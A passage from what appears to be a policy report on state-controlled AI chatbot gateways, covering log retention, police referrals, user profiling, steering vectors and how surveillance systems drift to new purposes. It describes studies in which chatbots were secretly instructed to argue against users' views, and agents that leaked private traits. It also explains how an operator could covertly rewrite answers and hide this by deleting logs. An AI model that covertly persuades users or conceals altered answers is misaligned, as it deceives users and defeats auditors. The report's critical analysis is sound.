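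The company trained its AI models on users' conversations, so deleting the chats may not remove them from the models. Jones points out that models can retain personal information and that outsiders can sometimes extract it. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy both children's data and the models it had built from that data. Jones wants the court to consider the same remedy.

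A contractor that runs a gateway for a ministry can go bankrupt, unlike the ministry itself, and its conversation logs could then pass to an unknown buyer. The risk is greater where operators must eventually support themselves, as South Korea's must after 2030. A contract that requires the logs to be destroyed if the company fails would protect users better than one that hands them to the state, which would give the government everyone's conversations.

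### Reporting users to the police

Companies can also send conversations to the police on their own initiative. Canadians have debated when companies should do so since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but had not told the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

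OpenAI described its decision in a letter to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to contact the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since lowered the threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* says the company promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time, and that the shooter had a second account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the company as saying it would now refer the banned account.

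Solomon said that OpenAI would also apply the new criteria to old cases and report any that met them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. If OpenAI does this, the police could receive conversations that people had under different rules, which is possible only because the company kept them.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, would instead require chatbot companies to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and to publish how often they use them. It would not require companies to have such procedures. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the bill would also create a regulator that could issue guidance on when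 services should contact the police. The bill was still at second reading in August, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), so reporting to the police remains voluntary in Canada.

Critics think companies will report more than the disclosure rule requires. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece on the website of a Canadian civil liberties group, warns that the police could receive private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The worry is reasonable, but the courts may put more pressure on companies than the bill does. Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Four days later,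 the province's attorney general said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A company that may have to pay damages for failing to report a threat, but pays nothing for a mistaken report, has good reason to report doubtful cases.

There could be many mistaken reports. In the earlier example of a filter looking for rare illicit prompts, about 99 of every 100 flags were wrong. Human review removes many such errors, but a reviewer who fears blame will let more of them through. Each error also does more harm when it leads to a police visit instead of a refused answer. On a gateway, the reviewer who decides whether to involve the police might be a government employee, in which case an official would have read the conversation before any referral.

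### Whether people ask less when they feel watched

Logs can affect people whose records never leave the operator, if knowing about the logs changes what they dare to ask. The best evidence comes from studies comparing people's behaviour before and after June 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied the volume of Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had people rate, among other things, whether searching for each term might get them into trouble with the US government. After the 2013 Snowden revelations, searches for the riskier terms fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index, compared with other terms. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects.

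Jonathon Penney found a larger effect on Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles from January 2012 to August 2014, choosing the articles with a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. Views had been rising before the revelations of June 2013. They then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and continued to decline.

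Neither study can rule out other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded anyway. Page views also don't show who stopped reading or why. But the two studies used different websites and measures and found changes in the same direction. The readers in Penney's study didn't need an account, so a gateway that identifies each user by name could plausibly deter people more, although these figures don't show by how much.

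Researchers could repeat the test on chatbots by comparing prompts about violence, drugs or mental illness before and after OpenAI announced that it would report more users to the police. Google and Wikipedia publish figures on what people look up, but only the AI companies know what people ask chatbots. The operator of a national gateway would have these figures for a whole country, but might not want to publish a fall in questions about the government.

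Many chatbot users may not feel watched. Schroeder said that people disclose far more to chatbots that seem human. Jones describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester anything she shared would stay between them. People who believe such a promise don't censor themselves, so their logs contain more that could harm them.

### The case for keeping logs

Operators have good reason to keep conversations for a time, because someone planning an attack can spread the preparation over many prompts that look harmless one by one. An operator that stores nothing can't see the pattern. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days for a similar purpose.

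Records also help people who have suffered harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims would be hard to prove without the conversations. The parties have since settled. The Korean proposal to require that chats be preserved is also meant to help people who have suffered harm.

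Auditors also need conversation logs, because the strongest evidence that a gateway is secretly rewriting answers is a log of both what the model wrote and what the user received. An operator that wanted to hide the rewriting could delete that log and call the deletion a privacy measure.

These purposes don't all require the same log. OpenAI already had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, and its staff had reviewed them. The failure, if it was one, was in the threshold for calling the police, and storing more conversations from other people would not have changed the decision. A dispute over a harmful answer requires only the record of one account, and the user could keep her own copy. An auditor looking for censorship mainly needs the operator's rules and a record of each change it made, which can be checked against a sample of conversations.

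Even when records exist, an injured person or a regulator may not be able to see them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

An operator could meet most of these needs by deleting conversations after a few weeks and preserving individual accounts when a complaint or investigation begins. But a court can suspend that policy for everyone, as the New York Times order shows. Only text that the operator never stored is safe from such an order.

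## Stored preferences and profiles of users

A gateway operator that deletes conversations after a few weeks can still keep what it learned from them. The gateway uses stored preferences to adapt its answers to each person. These may amount to a page of notes or a short list of numbers per user, and the operator can keep them for as long as the account exists.

### Where the contents come from

Users supply some of the stored information themselves. They choose settings, write standing instructions such as "explain things simply", or fill in a questionnaire. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people about their hobbies, personality and recent life events. For one group, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a short description, in which a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task".

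*Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes two kinds of memories that commercial chatbots store: saved memories, which the user has asked the chatbot to keep, and reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats. Users can switch off both kinds, but they can view and delete individual entries only for saved memories.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 65 users, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a request to remember something. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health or religion unless the user asks. But about 7% of the memories contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, and 54% of the people with saved memories had at least one of these. GPT-4o sorted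 the memories and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

Software can also infer profile details that users never stated. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prints the instructions for one such system. They tell a model to read a conversation and list as many conclusions about the user as possible, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Scores of 0.9 and above are for facts the user stated clearly, while scores of 0.1 to 0.29 are for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". Another system, *PGMem* (2026), looks for lasting traits across recent conversations and writes each one as a few sentences beginning "The user".

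Suppose the tenant who asked about withholding rent later asks how to book a hall for a residents' meeting. A system like these might record "The user probably supports tenants' unions", with a confidence of 0.5. If the operator saves the sentence without the score, people who read her file may mistake the guess for a fact.

### Ten choices and a steering vector

Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, show how a few answers can change what a model writes. Their system gives a user about ten pairs of statements, one pair at a time, and asks which statement she prefers. One pair is "Keep communication casual and friendly" and "Maintain professional distance". Other pairs concern moral views. Each choice moves her score on one scale, such as formality or sarcasm.

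The system then needs a way to make the model more formal or more sarcastic. As a language model processes text, it represents each word fragment at every layer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The team prompts the model to write in two opposite styles, for example warm and cold, and averages the hidden states for each at a chosen layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector:

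*v* = average state for the warm text − average state for the cold text.

When the model later answers this user, the software adds the vector to the hidden states at the same layer:

new state = old state + *a* × *v*.

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The model's parameters don't change, so one copy can serve users with different vectors. Each vector takes a few kilobytes, and adding three at once slowed the model by less than 3%.

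Twenty people tried the system, and most finished the ten questions within three minutes. Between 70% and 85% of them thought the steered text was closer to the style they had asked for. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence. The group was small and mostly Western, and the models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, were old and simple. The team also built vectors for several participants from sample texts those participants had liked or disliked, so the pilot didn't cleanly test whether ten choices are enough.

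The same subtraction works for political views. Watson and colleagues describe running left-wing and right-wing responses, or authoritarian and libertarian ones, through a model and extracting the difference. A ministry could use that difference to give left-wing users the left-wing answers they prefer, or to push everyone's answers to the right.

A gateway can use this method only with models that it runs itself, because the method requires access to the models' hidden states. For Claude or GPT, the gateway would have to put a written description of the user into the prompt, where the provider can read it. Watson and colleagues found that plain text was the most reliable way to give models information about users.

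Earlier versions of the system, a long survey and a chat, had failed. People found the survey tiring and disliked giving sensitive data without a clear purpose. Switching to choices between two options cut the dropout rate by more than half. This format is more pleasant to use, but people who would hesitate to give their moral views on a government form may answer the same questions when they are presented as a quiz.

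### Who should decide how AI answers

Without stored preferences, every user gets the answers that a developer's staff thought best. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that the training that makes models polite and useful also fits them to the views of a narrow group, mostly from rich Western countries. Consulting the public has done little to change this. Anthropic gathered principles for its models from about 1,000 Americans but, according to Peter and Devlin, adopted only one of those principles in later models.

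In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposes giving communities the power to steer AI. When fake celebrity advertisements were defrauding people in Taiwan, the government sent 200,000 random text messages asking citizens what to do. A representative group of 447 then discussed the problem in groups of ten, and parliament unanimously passed new laws. Tang wants communities to have assistants tuned to their own dialects, history and norms, and people to be able to move their data between services.

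There is a good argument for letting citizens shape AI's answers, but it supports only some kinds of preference store. Taiwan's deliberation produced shared rules without creating a file on each participant. A gateway could let a town or a patients' association publish a set of instructions that any user could switch on. The operator would then hold one line about that user, though a line such as "uses the Catholic diocese's settings" still reveals the user's religion.

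Individual settings are useful too. A blind person shouldn't have to ask for descriptions instead of charts in every conversation. The benefits of detailed profiles are less clear. Over five days of conversations about relationships, Akbulut and colleagues found that how useful and competent people considered the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had a profile of them. They also cite a study in which users preferred answers from models trained on their own preferences.

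If an operator drafts the ten pairs of statements, citizens can choose only between views that it has already approved. Peter and Devlin warn of consultation that gives people no real influence. Watson and colleagues worry that personal settings could trap people in echo chambers, and suggest that institutions might have a central board keep preference vectors within set limits. That would be a reasonable precaution in a company, but on a national gateway it would let a state body decide how far citizens' political preferences may affect the answers they receive.

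### Why a profile can be more sensitive than a log

An official has to read a person's log to learn about them from it. Participants in the ChatGPT memory study had an average of 32 entries each, which would take a couple of minutes to read. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Steering vectors for 50 million people, at three kilobytes each, would take up 150 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

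Profiles are also easier to search than raw logs. Someone looking through logs for government critics has to guess the words they used or pay for a language model to read everything. If the profiles have a field for political views, a single query returns the list. The operator has already interpreted the conversations to build the profiles, possibly to improve recipe and travel suggestions.

Turning chat logs into a profile removes context that might protect the user. A log might show that someone asked for arguments in favour of a banned party to prepare for a school debate, while her profile might say only that she is interested in the party. She could explain the conversation to a court, but she may never find out that the profile entry exists.

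Stored profiles also affect what other people learn about a user, because AI agents increasingly draw on them when writing to hotels, employers and public offices on the user's behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models invented users, each with a private trait such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, and asked the models to handle routine bookings. A second model, playing the recipient, then read each reply and guessed the trait. One reply asked a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which points to diabetes without naming it.

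When Huang and colleagues also instructed the models to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the trait in under 1% of cases. The recipient still guessed it in 16% to 25% of cases, after correction for lucky guesses. These figures count a case as a leak if any of five replies gave the trait away within three guesses, so the risk from a single reply is lower. The bookings didn't require the private information, and an agent without access to the store couldn't have leaked it.

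### What models can infer from ordinary text

Experiments since 2023 show that language models can easily infer some traits from people's writing, but not others. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and tested nine models on eight traits, including age, income, location and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. GPT-4 placed one user in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there.

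The models did this at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. Removing personal details with commercial anonymisation tools didn't prevent it, because the models also used slang and context. However, the researchers decided the correct answers by reading the profiles, and they picked forums where people were likely to discuss themselves. The study therefore shows that models can match careful human readers on revealing text, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot use.

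*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses data closer to what a gateway operator would have. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their full ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves outright, then used an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to infer these traits from the rest. They scored the inferences with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

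| Trait | Group tested | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Country | All 1,057 users | 0.86 |
| Gender | All 1,057 users | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | All 1,057 users | 0.51 |
| Education | 212 users in India | 0.78 |
| Religion | 212 users in India | 0.71 |
| Voting preference | 212 users in India | 0.52 |

The first 5% of a person's history was usually enough to infer their country and gender. Country was fairly easy, since Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. Voting preference was much harder to infer, but ChatGPT histories were better for this than the same people's Google searches or YouTube viewing. Zaman and Garimella collected data on caste but chose not to try to infer it, because doing so could legitimise such profiling, though a government would face no technical barrier to trying.

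The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and good English as a sign that the user was American, so it classified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistanis abroad. It did not correctly identify anyone over 45. In a preference store, such errors would most affect people who don't fit the stereotypes, and those people might get worse answers for years without knowing why.

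Personality is harder to infer from a short text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews and found that they had limited ability to match people's scores on a standard questionnaire. More text may help a great deal. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study that built models of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview with each. These models reproduced people's survey answers with 85% accuracy. An operator with months of someone's conversations would have much more text than that, and could ask a model of that person questions it would never dare ask them directly.

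### Whether tailored answers persuade better

Stored profiles would be more dangerous if they made propaganda much more effective, but the evidence that they do is mixed and has recently weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) reports a much-cited experiment in which 900 people held short online debates with a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. Excluding debates in which the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time.

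That comparison can't show whether the personal facts were responsible, since GPT-4 may simply argue well. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate still favours tailoring, but the difference is no longer statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), so the data are also compatible with no effect.

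Larger studies find that tailoring adds little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 adapted to the reader's traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, two of its researchers, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), cautioned that better models or methods might yet show one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Giving a model the person's opinions, with or without demographic details, moved views by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

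Tailoring messages to people's psychology may work better than tailoring them to demographics. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's personality or ideology were more persuasive and made them more willing to pay or donate. But *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* found that personalised advertisements run on Meta's platforms did not draw significantly more engagement than ordinary ones.

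*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes the experiment most like a gateway, which ended in autumn 2026. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. Participants who already used AI had their old assistant write a summary of their preferences for the new one. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinion in another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

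Covert persuasion failed mainly because the chatbot had too few opportunities to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. This is reassuring about commercial chatbots, whose users can leave if the chatbot starts lecturing them, but the operator of a compulsory gateway could persuade openly because its users have no alternative. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the operator alters answers to political questions that users raise on their own.

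A profile can also help a propagandist without improving the argument. The operator can use it to find undecided people and argue with them, leaving opponents alone. The experiments mostly measured the effect of tailoring the message, not of choosing the audience.

### Where to keep the store

A gateway can work with a preference store in any of three places.

| Kept with | Who can read it | Who can change it | Other records within reach |
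|---|---|---|---|
| The state | The operator and any agency it admits | The operator, without the user noticing | Tax, health, benefit and police records, linked by the state login |
| The provider | The provider, and the state by legal demand | The provider, and the user in part | The provider's other products and advertising data |
| The user's device | The user and anyone who gets into the device | The user | Whatever the user adds |

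Storing users' preferences with the state is convenient because the same preferences work with every model behind the gateway, and no foreign company needs to hold them. But it also puts an inferred profile of each user beside official records about the same person. An official deciding a benefit claim could see "probably drinks heavily" next to the application.

A provider usually has less power over users than a state does, and people can spread their questions among several companies. But providers also have reasons to build detailed profiles, especially as chatbots begin to carry advertising. If a gateway sends all prompts through one account without a code for each user, the provider can't easily keep separate profiles. This protects citizens from the provider, but it means only the state can hold a complete file on each of them.

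Keeping a user's preferences and profile on her own device gives her the most control. She can read them, correct them and take them to another service, much as the American participants did with their summaries. Watson and colleagues kept preferences in a database on Amazon's cloud, but files of a few kilobytes would fit on any phone. However, someone who loses her phone may lose her settings, police can seize the phone, and people who use a library computer have nowhere to keep the files.

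A remote model can use preferences stored on the phone only if the device sends them with the question. The device can send only the relevant ones, such as "vegetarian" with a request for recipes. But a gateway that reads prompts can save what it receives and add its own inferences, and the ChatGPT histories show that some traits can be inferred from little text. Keeping preferences on the phone therefore protects the user only if the operator doesn't build a second profile from her prompts.

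## How a gateway's purpose can change after it is built

A gateway's operator can promise not to profile users and keep that promise for years, but whether it lasts a decade also depends on courts, later governments, intruders, and the companies that maintain the system. Older filtering and wiretapping systems offer precedents for all four, although the precedent for maintenance companies is weak.

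### New purposes added by a court

In 2004 the British telecoms company BT voluntarily began to block child abuse images with a system called Cleanfeed. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, Cleanfeed diverts web traffic bound for certain internet addresses to a separate machine, which blocks only particular pages.

BT knew at the time that copyright owners might want to use the system too. This risk is called function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes it was not approved for. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, recalls a BT director's assurance that the company "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great.

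Film studios pressed BT to block Newzbin2, a site that charged people for help in finding pirated films. The High Court had already found that an earlier version of the site infringed copyright on a large scale, but new owners had reopened it outside the court's reach. Since 2003, British law had let the High Court order an internet provider to act once the provider knew that someone was using its service to infringe copyright, but no court had yet used this power to order a block.

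*NewzBin2* (2011), a case note in a law journal, goes through BT's objections to a block, all of which the judge, Richard Arnold, rejected. BT argued that users could easily get round a block, but Arnold thought one would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of them. BT also warned that many similar requests would follow. Arnold replied that such cases were expensive, so copyright owners would concentrate on the worst offenders.

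Cleanfeed made the studios' case easier. McIntyre quotes a film industry representative who said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology. According to the judgment, the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution". BT could no longer argue that its obligations would be unclear, and it did not claim that the cost was excessive.

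The final order, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces, named Cleanfeed as a sufficient way to comply. The studios could add more of the site's addresses to the block by writing to BT. BT could no longer suspend Cleanfeed, even temporarily, without either getting the studios' written consent or risking a breach of the order.

British internet providers now block hundreds of sites, or thousands counting copies, according to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026). The courts extended blocking from copyright to trade marks, and then to unlicensed medicines in a case brought by the drug company Novo Nordisk. The High Court judge, Mellor, accepted in *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (2026) that "any form of civil or criminal wrongdoing will suffice". BT had fought the studios in 2011, but neither it nor the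 other providers appeared in court or opposed this order.

Few people would object to blocking the four sites in the first case, which sold counterfeit and unlicensed versions of weight-loss drugs. UK Human Rights Blog's *Novo Nordisk and others v BT and others* (2026) notes that the judge found no lawful products on any of them. But courts now do less checking before each new block. A later order lets Novo Nordisk "self-certify" further sites without returning to court, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *UK court weighs in to stop counterfeit pharmaceuticals with dynamic website blocking*. In the first case, the company's witness wrongly said that no other firm had permission to sell one of the drugs, liraglutide, in Britain or the EU, when several did. The witness found and corrected the mistake, which didn't affect the four sites, but a similar mistake in a self-certified block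 could cut off a lawful seller.

In May 2026 film studios won a court order covering any piracy service that meets set criteria, including sites that don't exist yet. The order lasts six months, and the studios must report to the court on how it works. Its text had not been published when ISPreview described it.

An AI gateway would attract similar requests. A publisher could ask a court to make the operator block prompts asking for the text of a novel, and a politician could ask the operator to suppress a claim that a court has ruled defamatory. An operator that already had a classifier to block questions about nerve agents could not argue that it lacked the means to comply.

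### Officials who turn a system on opponents

In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a private in South Korea's Defense Security Command, revealed files on floppy disks showing that the military agency was spying on civilians. Human Rights Watch (1991) put the number of people under regular surveillance at 1,300 or more, including politicians, labour leaders, academics and journalists. President Roh Tae-woo dismissed the defence minister and the head of the command, and the new minister said the command would stop domestic spying. A previous minister had told parliament in 1988 that the command would stop investigating civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seoul Poised to Rein in Intelligence Units*.

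The disclosure led to Korea's first lawsuit for damages over the state's use of personal data, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their information. *AI Governance and Information Rights*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview with the digital rights campaigner Chang Yeo-kyeong, links these events to the privacy act of 2011, which now covers the logs of "AI for All".

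But the command repeatedly began monitoring civilians again. After the Sewol ferry sank in 2014, one of its officers ordered surveillance of the victims' families. The Supreme Court upheld his suspended prison sentence, as Kim reports in *Former Gimu Unit Commander in 'Sewol Ferry Bereaved Families Surveillance' Case Sentenced*. A court also found that the command had collected information on Moon Jae-in's campaign during the 2017 presidential election, according to Asia Economy's *Court*.

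Moon won, and his government cut the command's powers in 2018. The next government restored them in 2022. In *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* (Hwang, 2026), a lawmaker from the now ruling party says the command had revived 12 of 47 abolished functions. Its commander was deeply involved in President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024. The defence ministry has since announced plans to dissolve the command, but one military official doubted this would make much difference, because its successors would still answer to a single official under the minister.

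Unlike a gateway, the command was an intelligence agency from the start and gathered its own files, so officials didn't need to repurpose a public service. Its history is more useful as evidence about promises to limit surveillance. Two defence ministers under President Roh said the spying would stop, and Moon's government later reduced the agency's powers, but the organisation survived and Yoon's government could use it again. A new government that took over a gateway would also inherit the logs and preference stores that citizens had filled under the previous government's rules.

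### Insiders and intruders

Manufacturers build wiretapping into telephone equipment so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. In Greece, intruders used that function to tap about 100 phones in 2004 and 2005, including those of the prime minister, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the method in *The Athens Affair*, using testimony to a parliamentary committee.

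Vodafone's Greek network ran on Ericsson switches. In these switches, one piece of software sends a copy of each tapped call to the police, and a separate program records each request for a tap. An auditor can compare the taps with the requests, and a tap without a request suggests that someone is listening illegally. Vodafone received the copying software in a routine upgrade in 2003 but had not bought the program that recorded requests. Its switches could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to check them against.

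Shortly before the August 2004 Athens Olympics, the intruders installed patches that altered 29 parts of the switches' software. The patches started taps directly and sent a copy of each call to one of the mobile phones the intruders had registered. The patches also stored the tapped numbers in a hidden area of memory and removed the related processes from the lists technicians used to see what was running.

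Nobody noticed the intrusion at Vodafone Greece until January 2005, when a switch began to report undelivered text messages. Ericsson found the unauthorised software that March. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders, and later that year wiped some access logs during an upgrade. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. The intruders were still unidentified in 2007. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to coverage collected by the podcast Darknet Diaries.

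A gateway that can log full conversations but has logging turned off is in a similar position to Vodafone's switches. Someone with access could turn logging on, and the operator might have no independent record of the change.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies over two years. The hackers also reached the systems that handle the authorities' wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. They also got into the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics.

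The wiretap systems were one of several targets, an FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Call records sit in ordinary company databases, so hackers would have had reason to break in even if the United States had no wiretapping law. The Greek case is better evidence that attackers can use a lawful interception function itself to spy.

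Governments' own systems are vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating an intrusion into a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The intruders had exploited a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach probably revealed whom the bureau was monitoring. A gateway would hold the conversations of far more people, who are not suspected of anything.

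### Influence by suppliers and operators

Geedge Networks, the Chinese company behind Pakistan's firewall, is the nearest precedent for a supplier's influence. The research group InterSecLab found that Geedge employees in China manage foreign customers' systems remotely. According to Global Voices, it also found that students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory receive data about those countries' internet users. Software updates can add functions that China has already tried out, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

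Geedge therefore has the access to change what a customer's firewall blocks or records, though nobody appears to have shown that it did so against a customer's wishes. The data sharing is a more definite abuse, because people in Myanmar or Ethiopia never agreed to let a laboratory in China use their data for research, and their governments may not have realised they were supplying it.

One company might write an AI gateway's software, another might host it, and a third might provide the model that classifies prompts. An update to that model could change what it classifies as extremism without anyone in the ministry editing a rule. A ministry could reduce this risk by running open-weight models on its own machines and deciding when to update them.

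A company that operates a gateway also has commercial interests. KT, for example, could profit if its assistant recommended its partners' shops and property listings. The Korean regulator's proposed ban on distorted answers would cover this risk. Users would find an advertiser's influence on the answers as hard to detect as censorship.

### What a gateway adds to existing state powers

A gateway makes more difference when a government wants to watch or steer many people than when it is investigating a single suspect. Governments can already order AI companies to hand over records or refuse certain requests. American phone companies must similarly help the police set up wiretaps when officers have a court order, although the law also forbids unauthorised interception, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explains. Detectives with a warrant can get a suspect's conversations from OpenAI, so a gateway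 would only save them time.

| | Compelling private companies | State-controlled gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Usually the accounts named in a demand | Every user, unless the system's design prevents it |
| Cost per target | Staff time and legal work for each demand | Almost nothing after the first |
| Company's cooperation | Necessary, and the company can go to court | Unnecessary if a ministry runs the gateway |
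| Visibility to the public | Court rulings and company reports, except where demands are secret | Mostly what the operator decides to publish |
| Silent change | Each company must alter its own system | One edit applies to everyone |

Monitoring people with software costs far less than monitoring them with a network of informants. In 1988 South Korean dissidents estimated that the main intelligence agency had up to 100,000 officers, agents and informants, or one for every 420 citizens, though the Los Angeles Times noted that nobody could confirm the figure. Under the assumptions that Nam made for the Korean chatbots, 23 million users who each ask four questions a day would receive 46 billion tokens of answers a day. One B200 processor running a medium-sized model can generate about 864 million tokens a day, and a model usually reads text faster than it writes it. About 53 processors could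 therefore read every answer, roughly a tenth of the number that the government is supplying for the chatbots.

Newzbin2 is the best evidence that building a system makes an existing legal power easier to use. The power to order a block dated from 2003, but the first order came in 2011, against a company that already had a suitable filter, Cleanfeed. The filter alone doesn't explain the timing. The studios also needed a ruling against the original site, and the case note predicted that they would pursue the other large providers next. But because the company had a working filter, it could not make several arguments that a provider without one could have made.

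Companies are an unreliable check on governments, as the British providers' silence in the Novo Nordisk case suggests, but some do resist. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI fought the order to hand over 20 million conversations. A gateway would remove most of that resistance, though a contractor running one could still refuse an instruction and risk losing its contract.

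People could follow the growth of website blocking in Britain because judges published their reasons. Private networks don't guarantee such openness. In 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks, but the agency withheld it for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing the report would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hack. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old telephone protocol that was one of the weaknesses in the report. An agency that withholds criticism of other people's networks would have even more reason to withhold criticism of its own gateway.

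How much control a gateway adds also depends on the country. China's registered chatbot companies must already report illegal use to the authorities, so a gateway would mainly let the state change rules faster. It would add the most control in countries where companies can refuse government demands and sometimes do. Those countries also tend to have courts that could restrain the gateway, but only if someone brings a case.

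### Surveillance by foreign companies and governments

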